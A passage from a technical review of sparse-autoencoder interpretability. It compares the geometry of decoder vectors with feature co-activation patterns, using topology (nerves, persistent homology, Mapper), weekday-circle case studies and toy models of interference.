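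A real dictionary has thousands of such features. In 768 dimensions, nearly all pairs of random unit vectors are between 1.34 and 1.49 apart, so most edges appear almost at once and fill whatever loops are still open. Building the complex for a whole dictionary also takes a lot of computation, since 4,096 features form about 11 billion possible triangles. Researchers therefore tend to choose a small cluster of features first and look for loops inside it, so they can only find loops that their clustering method has kept together.

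### Points and regions

The same procedure works on firing patterns if a researcher converts a co-activation measure into a distance, for example $1 - \phi$. Firing patterns also allow a more direct construction, called the nerve. Each feature fires on a set of tokens. The nerve has a node for each set, an edge for each pair of sets that share a token, a filled triangle for each three sets that all share a token, and so on.

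Each decoder vector is a point, so the topology of the decoder vectors is the shape of the dictionary. A feature's firing set is more like a region, the part of the data where the feature is active. The nerve of these regions estimates the shape of the data they cover.

The nerve lemma gives conditions under which this estimate is exact. If open regions cover a space, and each region and each non-empty overlap of two or more regions can be shrunk to a point within itself, then the nerve has the same number of pieces, loops and cavities as the space. A region that can be shrunk this way is in one piece and has no holes. Convex regions always meet these conditions.

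The two shapes can differ even when an SAE works perfectly. Suppose the hidden states for some concept fill a circle, and three features have decoder vectors 120 degrees apart on it. Each hidden state between two of these vectors is a positive combination of them, so assume that only those two features fire. Each pair of features then fires together on one third of the circle, but all three never do. The nerve is therefore an empty triangle, which has one loop, as the circle does. The decoder vectors have no loop at any distance threshold, because they are equally far apart and their triangle fills as soon as its edges appear.

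The nerve also contains information that a co-activation matrix lacks. Suppose three features each fire on two tokens, and each pair of features shares exactly one token. They might fire on tokens {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, or on {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Every count-based measure from the previous section gives the same scores in both cases. In the first case, no token is common to all three features, so the nerve is a hollow triangle, which forms a loop. In the second, all three share token 1, so the triangle is filled. A Vietoris–Rips complex built from pairwise scores would fill the triangle in both cases.

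### Place cells

Neuroscientists used this idea long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular region, called the cell's place field. If the fields cover the floor, the nerve built from cells that fire together should have one loop for each hole or obstacle the rat must walk around.

Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, tested this with simulated rats. They used five square environments with zero to four holes, and covered each with 70 randomly positioned place fields in each of 300 trials. Their method used only the firing records, and treated cells as firing together if they fired within 250 milliseconds of each other. A trial counted as correct only if all five computed homology groups matched those of the environment. These groups count the pieces, the loops and three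 kinds of higher-dimensional hole.

With little noise, the method was correct almost every time. When the researchers moved 10% of each cell's spikes to random times outside its field, it was still correct in more than half of the trials. They also pooled cells from different environments, so that no single floor could explain the firing. Every pooled trial produced higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor can't have. So we can sometimes tell from a nerve that its sets don't describe one coherent space. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* develops formal tests for this kind of consistency.

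These results relied on favourable conditions. Curto and Itskov assumed stable, convex fields of similar size, although their method tolerated considerable variation in size and some cells with several well-separated fields. The method could not detect holes much smaller than a field. According to *The importance of forgetting*, later simulations used persistent homology to find the number of cells, field sizes and firing rates needed to recover an environment's topology.

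### The weekdays by firing pattern

The decoder vectors of the seven weekday features form a loop regardless of when the features fire. Suppose a researcher looks for the co-activation structure by counting only weekday tokens, and each day is equally common.

If each feature fires only on its own day, no two features fire together. Phi is −0.17 for every pair, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The co-activation graph has no edges, and the nerve is seven separate points. In the Vietoris–Rips complex built from $1 - \phi$, all the edges appear together at 1.17, so no loop forms. Over a whole corpus, where weekday tokens are rare, phi between two weekday features would be just below zero, as it would be between a weekday feature and an unrelated rare feature that never fires with it.

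Suppose each feature fires on its own day and the next. The Monday and Tuesday features then share all the Tuesday tokens, so phi is 0.30 for neighbouring days and −0.40 for all other pairs. (Over a whole corpus, these values would approach 0.5 and 0.) With $1 - \phi$ as the distance, the loop reappears at 0.70 and lasts until 1.40. The nerve is also a ring, because neighbouring features share tokens but no three features have a token in common.

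The decoder vectors are the same in both cases. So if the decoder structure has a loop and the co-activation structure doesn't, the reason may simply be that each feature fires on a narrow part of the concept.

Which nerve describes the data better depends on what lies between the days. Models arrange the hidden states for weekdays in a circle, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B these states form seven clusters with little between them. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, made six copies of each, replacing the weekday with a different one each time, and subtracted the average of the seven hidden states to remove the effect of the preceding text. The remaining scatter within a day was 0.23 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

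They also tested whether points between neighbouring days stand for times of day, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday would mean late Monday. Adding a clock time to a sentence rotated the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the ring shifted it by one to two hours.

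This is fairly good evidence that the gaps are empty, at least for weekdays. It may not extend to continuously varying concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues left for later work.

If the data consist of seven clusters, the features that each fire on one day give the right nerve, with seven pieces and no loop. The features that each fire on two days violate the nerve lemma's condition, because each firing set is two separate clusters. Their loop reflects the order of the clusters around the circle, but it doesn't show that hidden states fill the circle. The decoder loop doesn't show this either, since persistent homology joins points across a gap even when the gap is empty.

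### When SAE features break the conditions

The nerve lemma seems at first to suit SAEs well. In the standard design, a feature fires when the dot product of its encoder vector with the hidden state exceeds a threshold. The hidden states that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces and their overlaps are convex.

A feature's half-space is convex, but the hidden states inside it can be in separate pieces. Hidden states occupy only part of the space, and a flat boundary can cut a curved shape into several pieces, just as one straight cut can remove both tips of a horseshoe. In BatchTopK SAEs, whether a feature fires also depends on how strongly other features fire, so the region where it fires may not be convex.

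General features cause a different problem. Suppose the dictionary with two-day features also contains a feature that fires on every weekday. It fires on the tokens that each neighbouring pair shares, so it fills the ring in the nerve, as the perpendicular decoder vector did above. The lemma doesn't apply, because the new feature's region goes all the way around the circle and so has a hole. O'Neill and colleagues found parent features that fire alongside each of their more specific children, and these could hide loops in the same way.

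Noise has the opposite effect, since a single stray token can add an edge to the nerve. Requiring a minimum number of shared tokens removes such edges, but also removes real overlaps between rare features. So a researcher who finds a loop should check that it persists across a range of minimum counts and does not depend on one very frequent or very rare feature.

### Mapper graphs of features

Mapper is a family of methods that summarise a set of points as a graph. They cover the points with overlapping groups, draw a node for each group, and join two nodes if their groups share a point. The graph is the nerve of the cover without the filled triangles. When the points are SAE features, the groups contain features rather than tokens, so the graph shows the shape of the dictionary under the chosen similarity measure.

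Ball Mapper is a version of Mapper with one main setting, the radius of its balls. It draws balls of that radius, each centred on one of the points, until they cover every point. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if their balls share a point.

The seven weekday vectors show how much the graph can depend on the cover. With a radius of 0.9, each ball contains a day and its two neighbours. Suppose the algorithm always chooses a day that no ball has covered yet, and it picks Monday, then Wednesday, then Friday. The first two balls share Tuesday and the last two share Thursday, but the Friday ball ends at Saturday and the Monday ball begins at Sunday. The graph is therefore a chain of three nodes, with a false break between Saturday and Sunday. Other choices of centre only move the break. A smaller radius gives seven unconnected nodes, and a larger one gives two joined nodes or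 a single node, so the graph has no loop at any radius. A circle with many more points wouldn't have this problem, but families of SAE features are often small.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied Ball Mapper to features of Gemma-2-2b. The tool estimates a radius from the distribution of cosine distances, then shrinks it by 10% at a time until no node contains more than five features. In the resulting graphs, a node with features for sugar, honey and bees lay between food and animals, and a chain of nodes led from computer science to mathematics.

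Yan and colleagues also plotted the same features with UMAP, a common method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness, which is a reason to prefer the graph for studying neighbourhoods. However, the evidence for the graphs is limited to a few selected examples. The researchers chose which features to include by matching concept words with automatically generated descriptions, which they acknowledge can be unreliable.

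BluelightAI graphed GPT-2 small's features using its own variant of Mapper. In one part of its main graph, the first of three successive nodes contained features for phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second for "connect" and "belong", and the third for "in conjunction with" and "according to". The company interpreted this as a progression towards more explicit relationships. A later graph had a long branch along which features went from abstract ideas to named people and organisations. But the nodes on that branch also contained other groups, including features for sports, video games and programming. The company selected the subsets that fitted the description and didn't compare them with randomly chosen paths, so it's hard to tell how unusual such a progression is.

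The main graph is also easy to misinterpret. In its post, the company said only that it compared features by cosine similarity, which readers could take to mean similarity between decoder vectors. Hansen later explained that the post's graphs came from correlations between features across a corpus, whereas the notebook released afterwards builds its graphs from decoder vectors. The progression of phrases is therefore part of the co-activation structure.

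In the decoder graph, Hansen found a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which had misleading automatic descriptions. He suggested that a single attention head might compute or read them all, but hadn't checked. BluelightAI built both kinds of graph from the same model's features but published no systematic comparison of them. Such comparisons have been difficult. *TopoAlign* (2026), which introduces a method for comparing Mapper graphs of visual representations, notes that earlier work either studied single graphs or matched their nodes by hand.

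BluelightAI has since built co-activation graphs for two small Qwen3 language models, using more than 573,000 features from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of later layers instead of rebuilding a hidden state. *Mapping Concept Evolution* describes how the company picked a group of two to five features that fire together, averaged their encoder vectors, and searched earlier layers for the features with the strongest positive weights onto that average. From a group for software exceptions in layer 12, the search led back to layer 11 features for fixing problems, layer 10 features for checking results, and layer 9 features for severe or mild illness.

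The weights make this more informative than a graph alone because they connect the group to the features that could have activated it. But the page describes only two case studies, and no experiment where the company switched off the earlier features to check whether the later group still fired.

### Automated searches for rings

A person has to spot the loops in a Mapper graph. PersLens tried to automate the search for loops in a small language model. It clustered decoder vectors by cosine similarity, collected the tokens on which each cluster's features fired, and rebuilt the hidden states for those tokens using only that cluster's features. It then reduced each cloud of rebuilt states to the 20 directions in which it varied most, because points in hundreds of dimensions are too spread out for loops to show clearly.

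The method uses decoder vectors to form the clusters and firing patterns to choose which tokens enter each cloud. It looks for a loop in the rebuilt hidden states, not in the arrangement of the decoder vectors. Seven weekday features that each fired on a different day, at varying strengths, would produce seven rays from the centre rather than a loop.

For each cloud, PersLens computed two "ring scores", which are high when one loop stands out from the others. One score measures how long the main loop lasts relative to the size of the cloud. The other uses the ratio of the distance at which the loop closes to the distance at which it appears.

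The search didn't find the circles for days and months that earlier researchers had found by inspection. Among its 1,000 spectral clusters, one of the highest-scoring had nominal p-values of 0.005 and 0.045 on the two scores. That cluster's features fired mostly on a capital "E" at the start of a text, as in "Efficacy" and "Ein", and its cloud contained several small loops instead of one large one.

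The p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. PersLens calculated them from the distribution of scores across the clusters, so they measure only how a cluster ranks among the others. About 5% of clusters would have a p-value below 0.05 even if none contained a real ring. A better baseline would be the scores recomputed after breaking the relationship under study, for instance by shuffling the activations among tokens.

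Another weakness of the ratio score is that it ignores the size of loops. In a second clustering, three of the five clusters with the highest ratio scores scored 0.0000 on the other measure, apparently because their main loops were tiny compared with the clouds.

The project's failure to find circles is weak evidence that such rings are rare. It used only a million tokens and an SAE that someone else had trained, and according to its write-up, either might explain the failure. The project also showed that a cluster with no circular meaning can have a high ring score.

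### Working out what a loop means

Even when a loop is real, researchers still have to work out what it represents. Persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology, can assign each point an angle that describes its position around the loop. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for neuroscience, uses one such angle for head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a certain way, and two for grid cells, whose activity forms the surface of a doughnut. But the angles alone don't show whether a loop represents the days of the week, the months or something else.

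*Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) proposes a method for this called CIRCOL. The researcher supplies a list of candidate angles, and the method picks the one that accounts for the loop with the least variation. It measures how much each candidate changes along every edge of the complex. Around a loop, these changes add up to a whole number of turns, and a candidate with zero turns doesn't explain the loop.

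On the weekday ring, the correct calendar angle changes by one seventh of a turn between neighbouring days, which adds up to one full turn. Without the weights that CIRCOL applies to edges, the squares of these changes add up to 0.14. A candidate that swaps Tuesday and Wednesday also makes one full turn, but it moves forwards, back and forwards again, and its squares add up to 0.27. The method would therefore choose the calendar order.

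Grande and Meilă tested CIRCOL on artificial circles and doughnuts, simulated molecules and recordings of a mouse's head-direction cells. In the mouse data, it correctly matched the loop to the direction the animal was facing. They then withheld that direction and tested CIRCOL on all 360 possible circular orders of seven chosen cells, and it selected the right one. A random guess had a 1 in 360 chance of being right, so this is strong evidence, though it comes from a single recording.

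The method also helps identify loops caused by noise. Grande and Meilă prove, for idealised smooth data, that no continuous candidate can match a loop that isn't in the underlying shape. A candidate made of random angles isn't continuous. In their tests, one such candidate partly matched a real loop, but the method rejected it because its variation was so high.

They didn't apply CIRCOL to language models. Weekday features would be a natural test, since they too have 360 possible circular orders, but the method needs a clear loop. Features that each fire on one day have no loop in their co-activation structure, and hidden states from ordinary text might not have a clear one either. Before Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding text, the scatter within each day was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, which could fill much of the hole.

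## How closely the two structures agree in trained models

Li and colleagues compared the two structures across the whole dictionary of one SAE and found that features that fire in the same stretches of text tend to have similar decoder vectors. Studies that looked at single tokens or small groups of features found more mixed results.

### A comparison across one dictionary

Li and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on hidden states from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. On average, 41 of these features are active on a token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and took at most four blocks of 256 tokens from each. They clustered the features once by co-activation and once by cosine similarity. Both times they used spectral clustering, a method for finding groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

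Clustering the features into two groups, with phi as the score, gave groups of roughly equal size, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three clusters, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder vectors, each group mostly occupied its own region. Li and colleagues call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

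The code and mathematics features formed a group under all five co-activation measures, so that division doesn't depend on the choice of formula. The phi clusters matched the cosine clusters best and were the easiest to predict from the decoder vectors, perhaps because phi corrects for chance. But trying five measures and reporting only the one that agrees best with the decoder vectors will give an estimate of the agreement at the high end.

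In both layers, features had higher phi with their nearest neighbours by cosine than with randomly chosen features, but the difference was smaller in layer 0. Li and colleagues don't explain this, though two of their other observations suggest a reason. Many features in early layers respond to a single token. Also, in a set of word pairs, the main direction of variation in layer 0 tracked word length, and words of similar length have no particular tendency to appear in the same documents.

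### How strong a match of 954 standard deviations is

Li and colleagues report that the mutual information between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled labels, and that the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its value for random decoder vectors. These figures leave no real doubt that the two structures are related, but they don't measure how closely.

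A result many standard deviations above chance can still reflect weak agreement. Suppose two clusterings each divide 16,000 features into equal halves. Randomly shuffling the labels would make their adjusted mutual information vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A result 954 standard deviations above zero would then be a score of only 0.06, where identical clusterings score 1. The two clusterings would agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

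The number of standard deviations also depends on factors unrelated to the strength of the match. In a dictionary four times as large, the same 64% agreement would be about 3,800 standard deviations from chance. If one counted the features on which the two clusterings agree, instead of computing mutual information, the result would be about 36 standard deviations from chance. So the gap between 954 and 74 is not evidence that the first test found a closer match than the second.

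The score implied by 954 standard deviations also depends on the number of clusters. It would be about 0.16 with ten equal clusters instead of two, and higher with more. The match could therefore be anywhere from weak to strong, and part of it may come from how often features fire, which neither baseline controls for.

### What a window of 256 tokens counts as firing together

Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 blocks of 256 tokens, and 100 of the blocks contain computer code. One feature fires on opening brackets and another on closing brackets, each on ten tokens in every block of code and nowhere else. The two features always appear in the same blocks, so phi computed over blocks is 1, but they never fire on the same token, so phi computed over tokens is −0.004. If their decoder vectors are similar, the vectors agree with the firing patterns when phi is computed over blocks but not when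 it is computed over tokens.

A long window also counts many more pairs of features as firing together. A token with 41 active features gives 820 pairs. If 2,000 different features fire somewhere in a block, the block gives about 2 million pairs, and the two features in most of those pairs have little in common except the subject or style of the text.

Li and colleagues found that features used in the same kinds of text tend to have similar decoder vectors. They did not show this for features that fire on the same token, and their abstract limits the claim to clusters "at coarse enough scale". The opposite could even hold for single tokens. If two features have very similar vectors, the SAE can often reconstruct an activation nearly as well with one as with both, so the sparsity penalty discourages it from using both on one token.

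This matters for BluelightAI's question about separate pathways. If a model detects French text in two ways, the two resulting features should fire on the same tokens. Counts over 256 tokens can't distinguish such a pair from any two features that are common in French text.

### Structure in firing but not in the decoder matrix

In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer-science abstracts. They found clear groups in the SAEs' firing patterns but none in the decoder vectors, which at first seems the reverse of the result for Gemma.

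To find feature families, they first dropped links with one-directional co-activation scores below 0.1. They then kept the strongest links that connect the features without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A family is a parent feature and all the features you can reach from it by following these links. To find overlapping families, they removed the parents and repeated the procedure.

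Features fired together about 5 times as often within families as between them in the smallest astrophysics SAE, and about 8 times as often in the smallest computer-science SAE. These ratios partly reflect the method, because O'Neill and colleagues built the families from the strongest links, and strong links exist by chance even in random data. The computer-science result also depends on the measure, since the ratio fell to 0.9 when the researchers weighted joint firings by activation strength.

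Their better evidence comes from the meanings of the families. They had a language model write one description for each family and then use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's features. The median F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across the six SAEs. The lowest-scoring families seemed mostly spurious.

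O'Neill and colleagues analyzed the decoder matrix with a method from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The method checks whether a dictionary divides into groups of features, each with its own set of dimensions that the other groups don't use. If it does, one could reorder the features and rotate the space so that the nonzero weights form separate blocks. In that paper's SAE, about a quarter of the features mostly used a quarter of the dimensions. These features all fired on fewer than 100 different vocabulary tokens, whereas some of the others fired on up to 1,000. O'Neill and colleagues found no meaningful blocks or clusters in their own SAEs, either with this method or with a second way of reordering the features.

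This doesn't contradict the result for Gemma, because the block test is much stricter. It checks for groups that are perpendicular to each other, while Li and colleagues would find a match even if cosines were only slightly higher within two groups than between them. The texts also differ. Gemma's features divided most clearly between code or mathematics and ordinary English, and a collection of astrophysics abstracts has no such division.

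The absence of blocks suggests that families don't occupy separate parts of the embedding space. It doesn't show that the features within a family have dissimilar vectors. To show that, one would have to compare the cosines within families with the cosines between them.

O'Neill and colleagues compare the two kinds of similarity directly for a few features, although across two dictionaries. For each of eight machine-learning features in an astrophysics SAE, they found the feature in a computer-science SAE with the most similar decoder vector. The best match had a cosine of 0.90 between decoder vectors and an activation similarity of 0.77. But two features that both represent artificial neural networks had a cosine of 0.64 and an activation similarity of only 0.02. Over the eight pairs, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity is about 0.56, but this estimate is too uncertain with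 so few pairs to support much of a conclusion about the rest of the dictionary.

### The search for circles

The best-known small group is the circle of weekdays, which researchers found by comparing the two structures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that a model represents in two or more inseparable dimensions. They excluded cases where the dimensions are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, and cases that are really several alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

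They reasoned that an SAE should represent such a concept with a cluster of similar decoder vectors. If the SAE had only a few vectors for a circle, several would have to fire together to reconstruct the points in between, and the sparsity penalty discourages this. The SAE should therefore learn many vectors around the circle, so that every point has one nearby. Neighbouring vectors would have high cosine similarity, so clustering by cosine similarity would put them in one group.

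If this reasoning is right, clustering by co-activation should work badly for the same concepts. Features on opposite sides of the circle would never fire on the same token, and even neighbours would do so only occasionally.

Engels and colleagues clustered the features of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the hidden states using only that cluster's features, then plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. The plots showed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for the days and months in Mistral 7B.

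Engels and colleagues also automatically scored each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on how far its reconstructions met their two conditions. The known circles, for days, months and years, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When the two scores were combined differently, months fell to 105th while the other two stayed near the top. Many clusters with no obvious interpretation scored as well as these circles or better. The researchers were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable shapes. They might have failed to understand some, the shapes might need more than two dimensions, their clustering might have missed some, or there might be few to find.

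A co-author gave more detail in a comment on Mendel's post for Apollo Research. The team plotted the 500 GPT-2 clusters with the highest average cosines, and the co-author listed 12 that might have interesting structure, including numbers arranged by value, "up" against "down", and Republican against Democrat. Of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, only those for days and months seemed clearly interesting. The team had also tried clustering features by co-activation, using Jaccard similarity, but this "didn't yield interesting clusters like cosine similarity did".

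The failure with Jaccard would be expected if the features for a circle have similar vectors but seldom fire together. But it is weak evidence of this, because the comment gives no numbers and doesn't describe what happened to the weekday features. They might have been scattered among many clusters, or stayed together in a cluster with so many other features that the circle was hard to see.

Cosine clustering can also miss circles, as it did for PersLens. Engels and colleagues judged their plots by eye, so their search favoured shapes that are easy to recognise in two dimensions.

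### Why the circle is clearer in the reconstructions

Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, replied to the same post after looking at the decoder vectors of the weekday features on their own. He could recover the correct order of the days from them, but the pattern was much less obvious than in the reconstructions. He also noticed that the features tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. He concluded that co-occurrence "may matter a lot in particular subspaces".

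The two plots differ because a plot of decoder vectors has one point for each feature, however rarely the feature fires, while a plot of reconstructions has one point for each token. Each token's position depends on which features fire and how strongly. If Tuesday tokens activate one feature at 0.7 and another at 0.4, their reconstruction lies between the two decoder vectors, at a point that the decoder plot doesn't show.

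The circle that Engels and colleagues plotted therefore depends on both the decoder vectors and the firing patterns. The plot is good evidence about the hidden states that the SAE reconstructs, but the circle is less visible in the decoder structure than the plot suggests.

Bloom's observation suggests that the real weekday features in GPT-2 small are closer to the hypothetical set described earlier in which each feature fires on two neighbouring days and the co-activation structure has a loop. So decoder structure and co-activation structure may agree better for weekdays than we would expect from the sparsity argument alone. Testing this would require checking whether features that share a day also have neighbouring vectors.

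A later post, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold*, examined firing patterns with a cross-layer transcoder. It compared three representations of the day of the week that a model is predicting, including the transcoder's feature activations at layer 20. The days formed a circle in the right order in all three. The circle was cleanest in the feature activations, where the examples for each day were closest together.

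In that plot, two days are close when they activate the same features to similar degrees. This makes it more likely that the order of the days is present in the firing patterns and not only in the vectors. But the comparison covers a single concept and relies partly on how the plots look. It also arranges days by the features they activate, whereas a co-activation structure arranges features by the tokens they fire on. The days can form a clean circle even when most pairs of features never fire together.

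### Groups that fire on the same token

Clarke and colleagues started from firing patterns on single tokens rather than from vectors. They found that most features fire independently, but a small fraction form clusters that fire together more often than chance would predict. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a paper from the same project, reports such clusters in both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, and reports that they map out interpretable subspaces. For example, one set of features shifts gradually from "some of" to "all of".

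The paper describes two roles for these clusters. In some, the features combine to give a more specific meaning. In others, they help resolve ambiguity in the text. Most of the features can still be interpreted individually.

Clarke and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the measure with which Engels and colleagues had found nothing interesting. Co-activation can therefore lead to meaningful groups, and the earlier failure may have been due more to the details of the search than to firing patterns in general. Goodfire's more recent method also starts from firing patterns.

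The results vary with the size of the SAE. Clarke reports in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that the clusters become smaller and rarer as the dictionary gets wider, and suggests that they are a phenomenon of small SAEs with coarse features. The feature families in scientific abstracts show a similar trend. The ratio of joint firing within families to joint firing between them fell from 5.1 in the smallest SAE to 2.0 in the largest for astrophysics, and from 8.4 to 1.8 for computer science. But the largest SAEs also used 64 features per abstract instead of 16, so width may not be the only cause.

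If the trend is general, the two structures should agree less on single tokens as dictionaries grow. Feature splitting would produce more features with similar vectors, such as the two "topology" features, but fewer groups of features would fire together. Comparing SAEs of several widths trained on the same layer could test this.

More recent work provides some evidence of a link at the level of tokens, but the effect is small. Levinson's penalty on predictable decoder vectors lowered the mean absolute phi by only about 2% relative to the average of his ordinary SAEs. Because that mean covers all pairs, most of them unrelated, it can't show whether phi changed more for pairs with similar vectors.

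*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the whole set of features active on a text as a unit, and its clustering experiments give preliminary evidence that such sets are meaningful. But when the researchers changed a text's meaning in controlled ways, how much the set changed didn't match how much the meaning had changed for people. Firing patterns over a few tokens may therefore depend on wording in ways that average out over thousands of documents. If so, two features could also look mismatched in a small sample of text because of how its sentences are phrased.

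### Documents and tokens, dictionaries and small groups

Agreement across a whole dictionary is almost no evidence of agreement within any particular small group. A dictionary of 16,000 features has roughly 128 million pairs, and 100 groups of seven features would contain only 2,100 of them, so all 100 groups could be completely mismatched and barely change the overall agreement.

Engels and colleagues found five clear circles among roughly 3,000 clusters in two models. This shows that groups of similar vectors sometimes have a precise internal order, but not that a typical group does. Both models are now old, and an SAE with different settings would divide the same concepts among its features differently.

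The choice of window matters most for pairs of features that have similar vectors and fire in many of the same documents but rarely on the same token, as the two bracket features might. Such pairs raise the agreement that Li and colleagues measured over 256-token windows, but would lower it if firing were compared token by token.

A researcher could identify such pairs by computing phi in windows of 1, 16 and 256 tokens. If two features represent alternatives within one concept, phi should be close to zero for single tokens and rise in longer windows. If they detect the same thing in different ways, phi should already be high for single tokens. Only pairs of the second kind with dissimilar vectors are candidates for the separate pathways that BluelightAI asked about.

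## Why a model may align or separate features that fire together

When two features fire together, interference between them can damage or improve what a network reads out. Training should push their directions apart if the interference does damage and bring them closer if it helps. Researchers have found both outcomes in small networks trained on known features. Which one occurs depends largely on how many dimensions the network has and how the features are correlated.

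### When interference is noise

Elhage and colleagues begin with a version of their toy network that has no ReLU. For independent and equally important features, its loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first term falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second term measures interference, and positive and negative dot products of the same size raise it equally.

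Adding the ReLU removes part of this penalty. If only one feature is active, a negative dot product pushes the other feature's readout below zero, and the ReLU resets it to zero, the correct value. Two features that never fire together can therefore share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the network recovers both perfectly. But if both fire at strength 1, they cancel and the network loses both.

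Features that fire together cause an error that the ReLU can't remove. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.2, and the strengths at which they fire are unrelated. If they fire at 0.3 and 0.9, the readout of the first is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48 instead of 0.3. The ReLU doesn't change positive values, and a fixed bias can correct only the average error.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on sets of ground-truth features. The features in each set were always active on the same inputs, but their strengths varied independently. When a network had two dimensions for two pairs of features, each feature's direction was perpendicular to its partner's. When a network had ten dimensions for two sets of ten features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so each set used all ten dimensions and overlapped with the other. When the features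 in a pair were never active together, their directions were opposite.

When three correlated pairs had to share only two dimensions, the features in each pair had neighboring directions instead of perpendicular ones. As the researchers made the features active more often, the pairs merged one at a time. None had merged when each feature was active on less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had by about 25%. The network represents a merged pair $a$ and $b$ with a single direction for $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and loses the difference between them.

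Two features with a phi coefficient of 1 can have a cosine of 0, because phi doesn't measure their strengths, which can vary independently. On this account, a model with enough room should give features that fire together dissimilar vectors whenever they carry different information. This would not require the separate pathways for similar information that BluelightAI suggested.

In the toy results, the cosine still rises with co-activation, from −1 for partners that never fire together to 0 for partners that always do. Taking absolute values reverses this relationship, which is another reason to keep the sign.

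The view that interference is harmful is still common. For example, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats larger positive dot products as more likely to corrupt a feature's reconstruction.

### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues argue that the account of interference as noise does not explain why related features cluster, because it is based on artificial data. Features in real text are correlated in large groups, and a network can use those correlations.

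Their derivation starts with a linear autoencoder that compresses $d$ features into $m$ dimensions and uses the same weights $W$ to compress and to reconstruct. Let $f$ be the vector of feature values with their averages subtracted. The reconstruction is $\hat{f} = W^\top W f$, so for feature $i$

$$\hat{f}_i = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \mathcal{I}_i, \qquad \mathcal{I}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

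The first part is the signal from the feature itself, and $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the interference. If $\varepsilon_i = f_i - \hat{f}_i$ is the reconstruction error, rearranging gives

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big) f_i - \varepsilon_i$$

The best linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis (PCA), so $W^\top W$ projects the data onto the $m$ directions in which they vary most. If the data's covariance matrix has rank at most $m$, the data vary only in those directions, so the projection loses nothing and $\varepsilon_i = 0$. The interference is then $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, which is proportional to the feature's own value and adds exactly the part missing from the signal.

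For example, suppose twelve month features vary together around a circle, so all their variation fits in two dimensions. Each $\|w_i\|^2$ is then 2/12, or 1/6. When January has a value of 1, its own direction supplies 1/6 of the reconstruction and the other eleven months supply 5/6. Even July contributes +1/6, because its value is −1 and its direction is opposite to January's.

This solution also needs smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights of a projection onto $m$ dimensions is $m$. A network that instead filters out interference with a ReLU needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it stores, so its sum is about $d$ if it stores all $d$ features. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is 1,000 for the projection and about 10,000 for the ReLU network. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared weights, therefore favours using the correlations.

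### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows when alignment is worthwhile is the linear compression of two features into one dimension. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$.

If the two features have the same direction, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, the network reconstructs each as the average of the two. The error on the first is $(f_1 - f_2)/2$, which has variance $(2 - 2r)/4 = (1-r)/2$. The error on the second has the same variance, so the total loss is $1 - r$. If the network drops one feature and stores the other perfectly, the total loss is 1.

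With $r = 0.8$, alignment loses 0.2 instead of 1. With $r = 0$, the two options are equally good, and with a negative correlation, pointing the features in opposite directions would be better.

However, two perpendicular directions would lose no information if a second dimension were available. Alignment reduces the loss when there are too few dimensions. When there are enough, its only advantage here is a smaller weight norm, 1 instead of 2.

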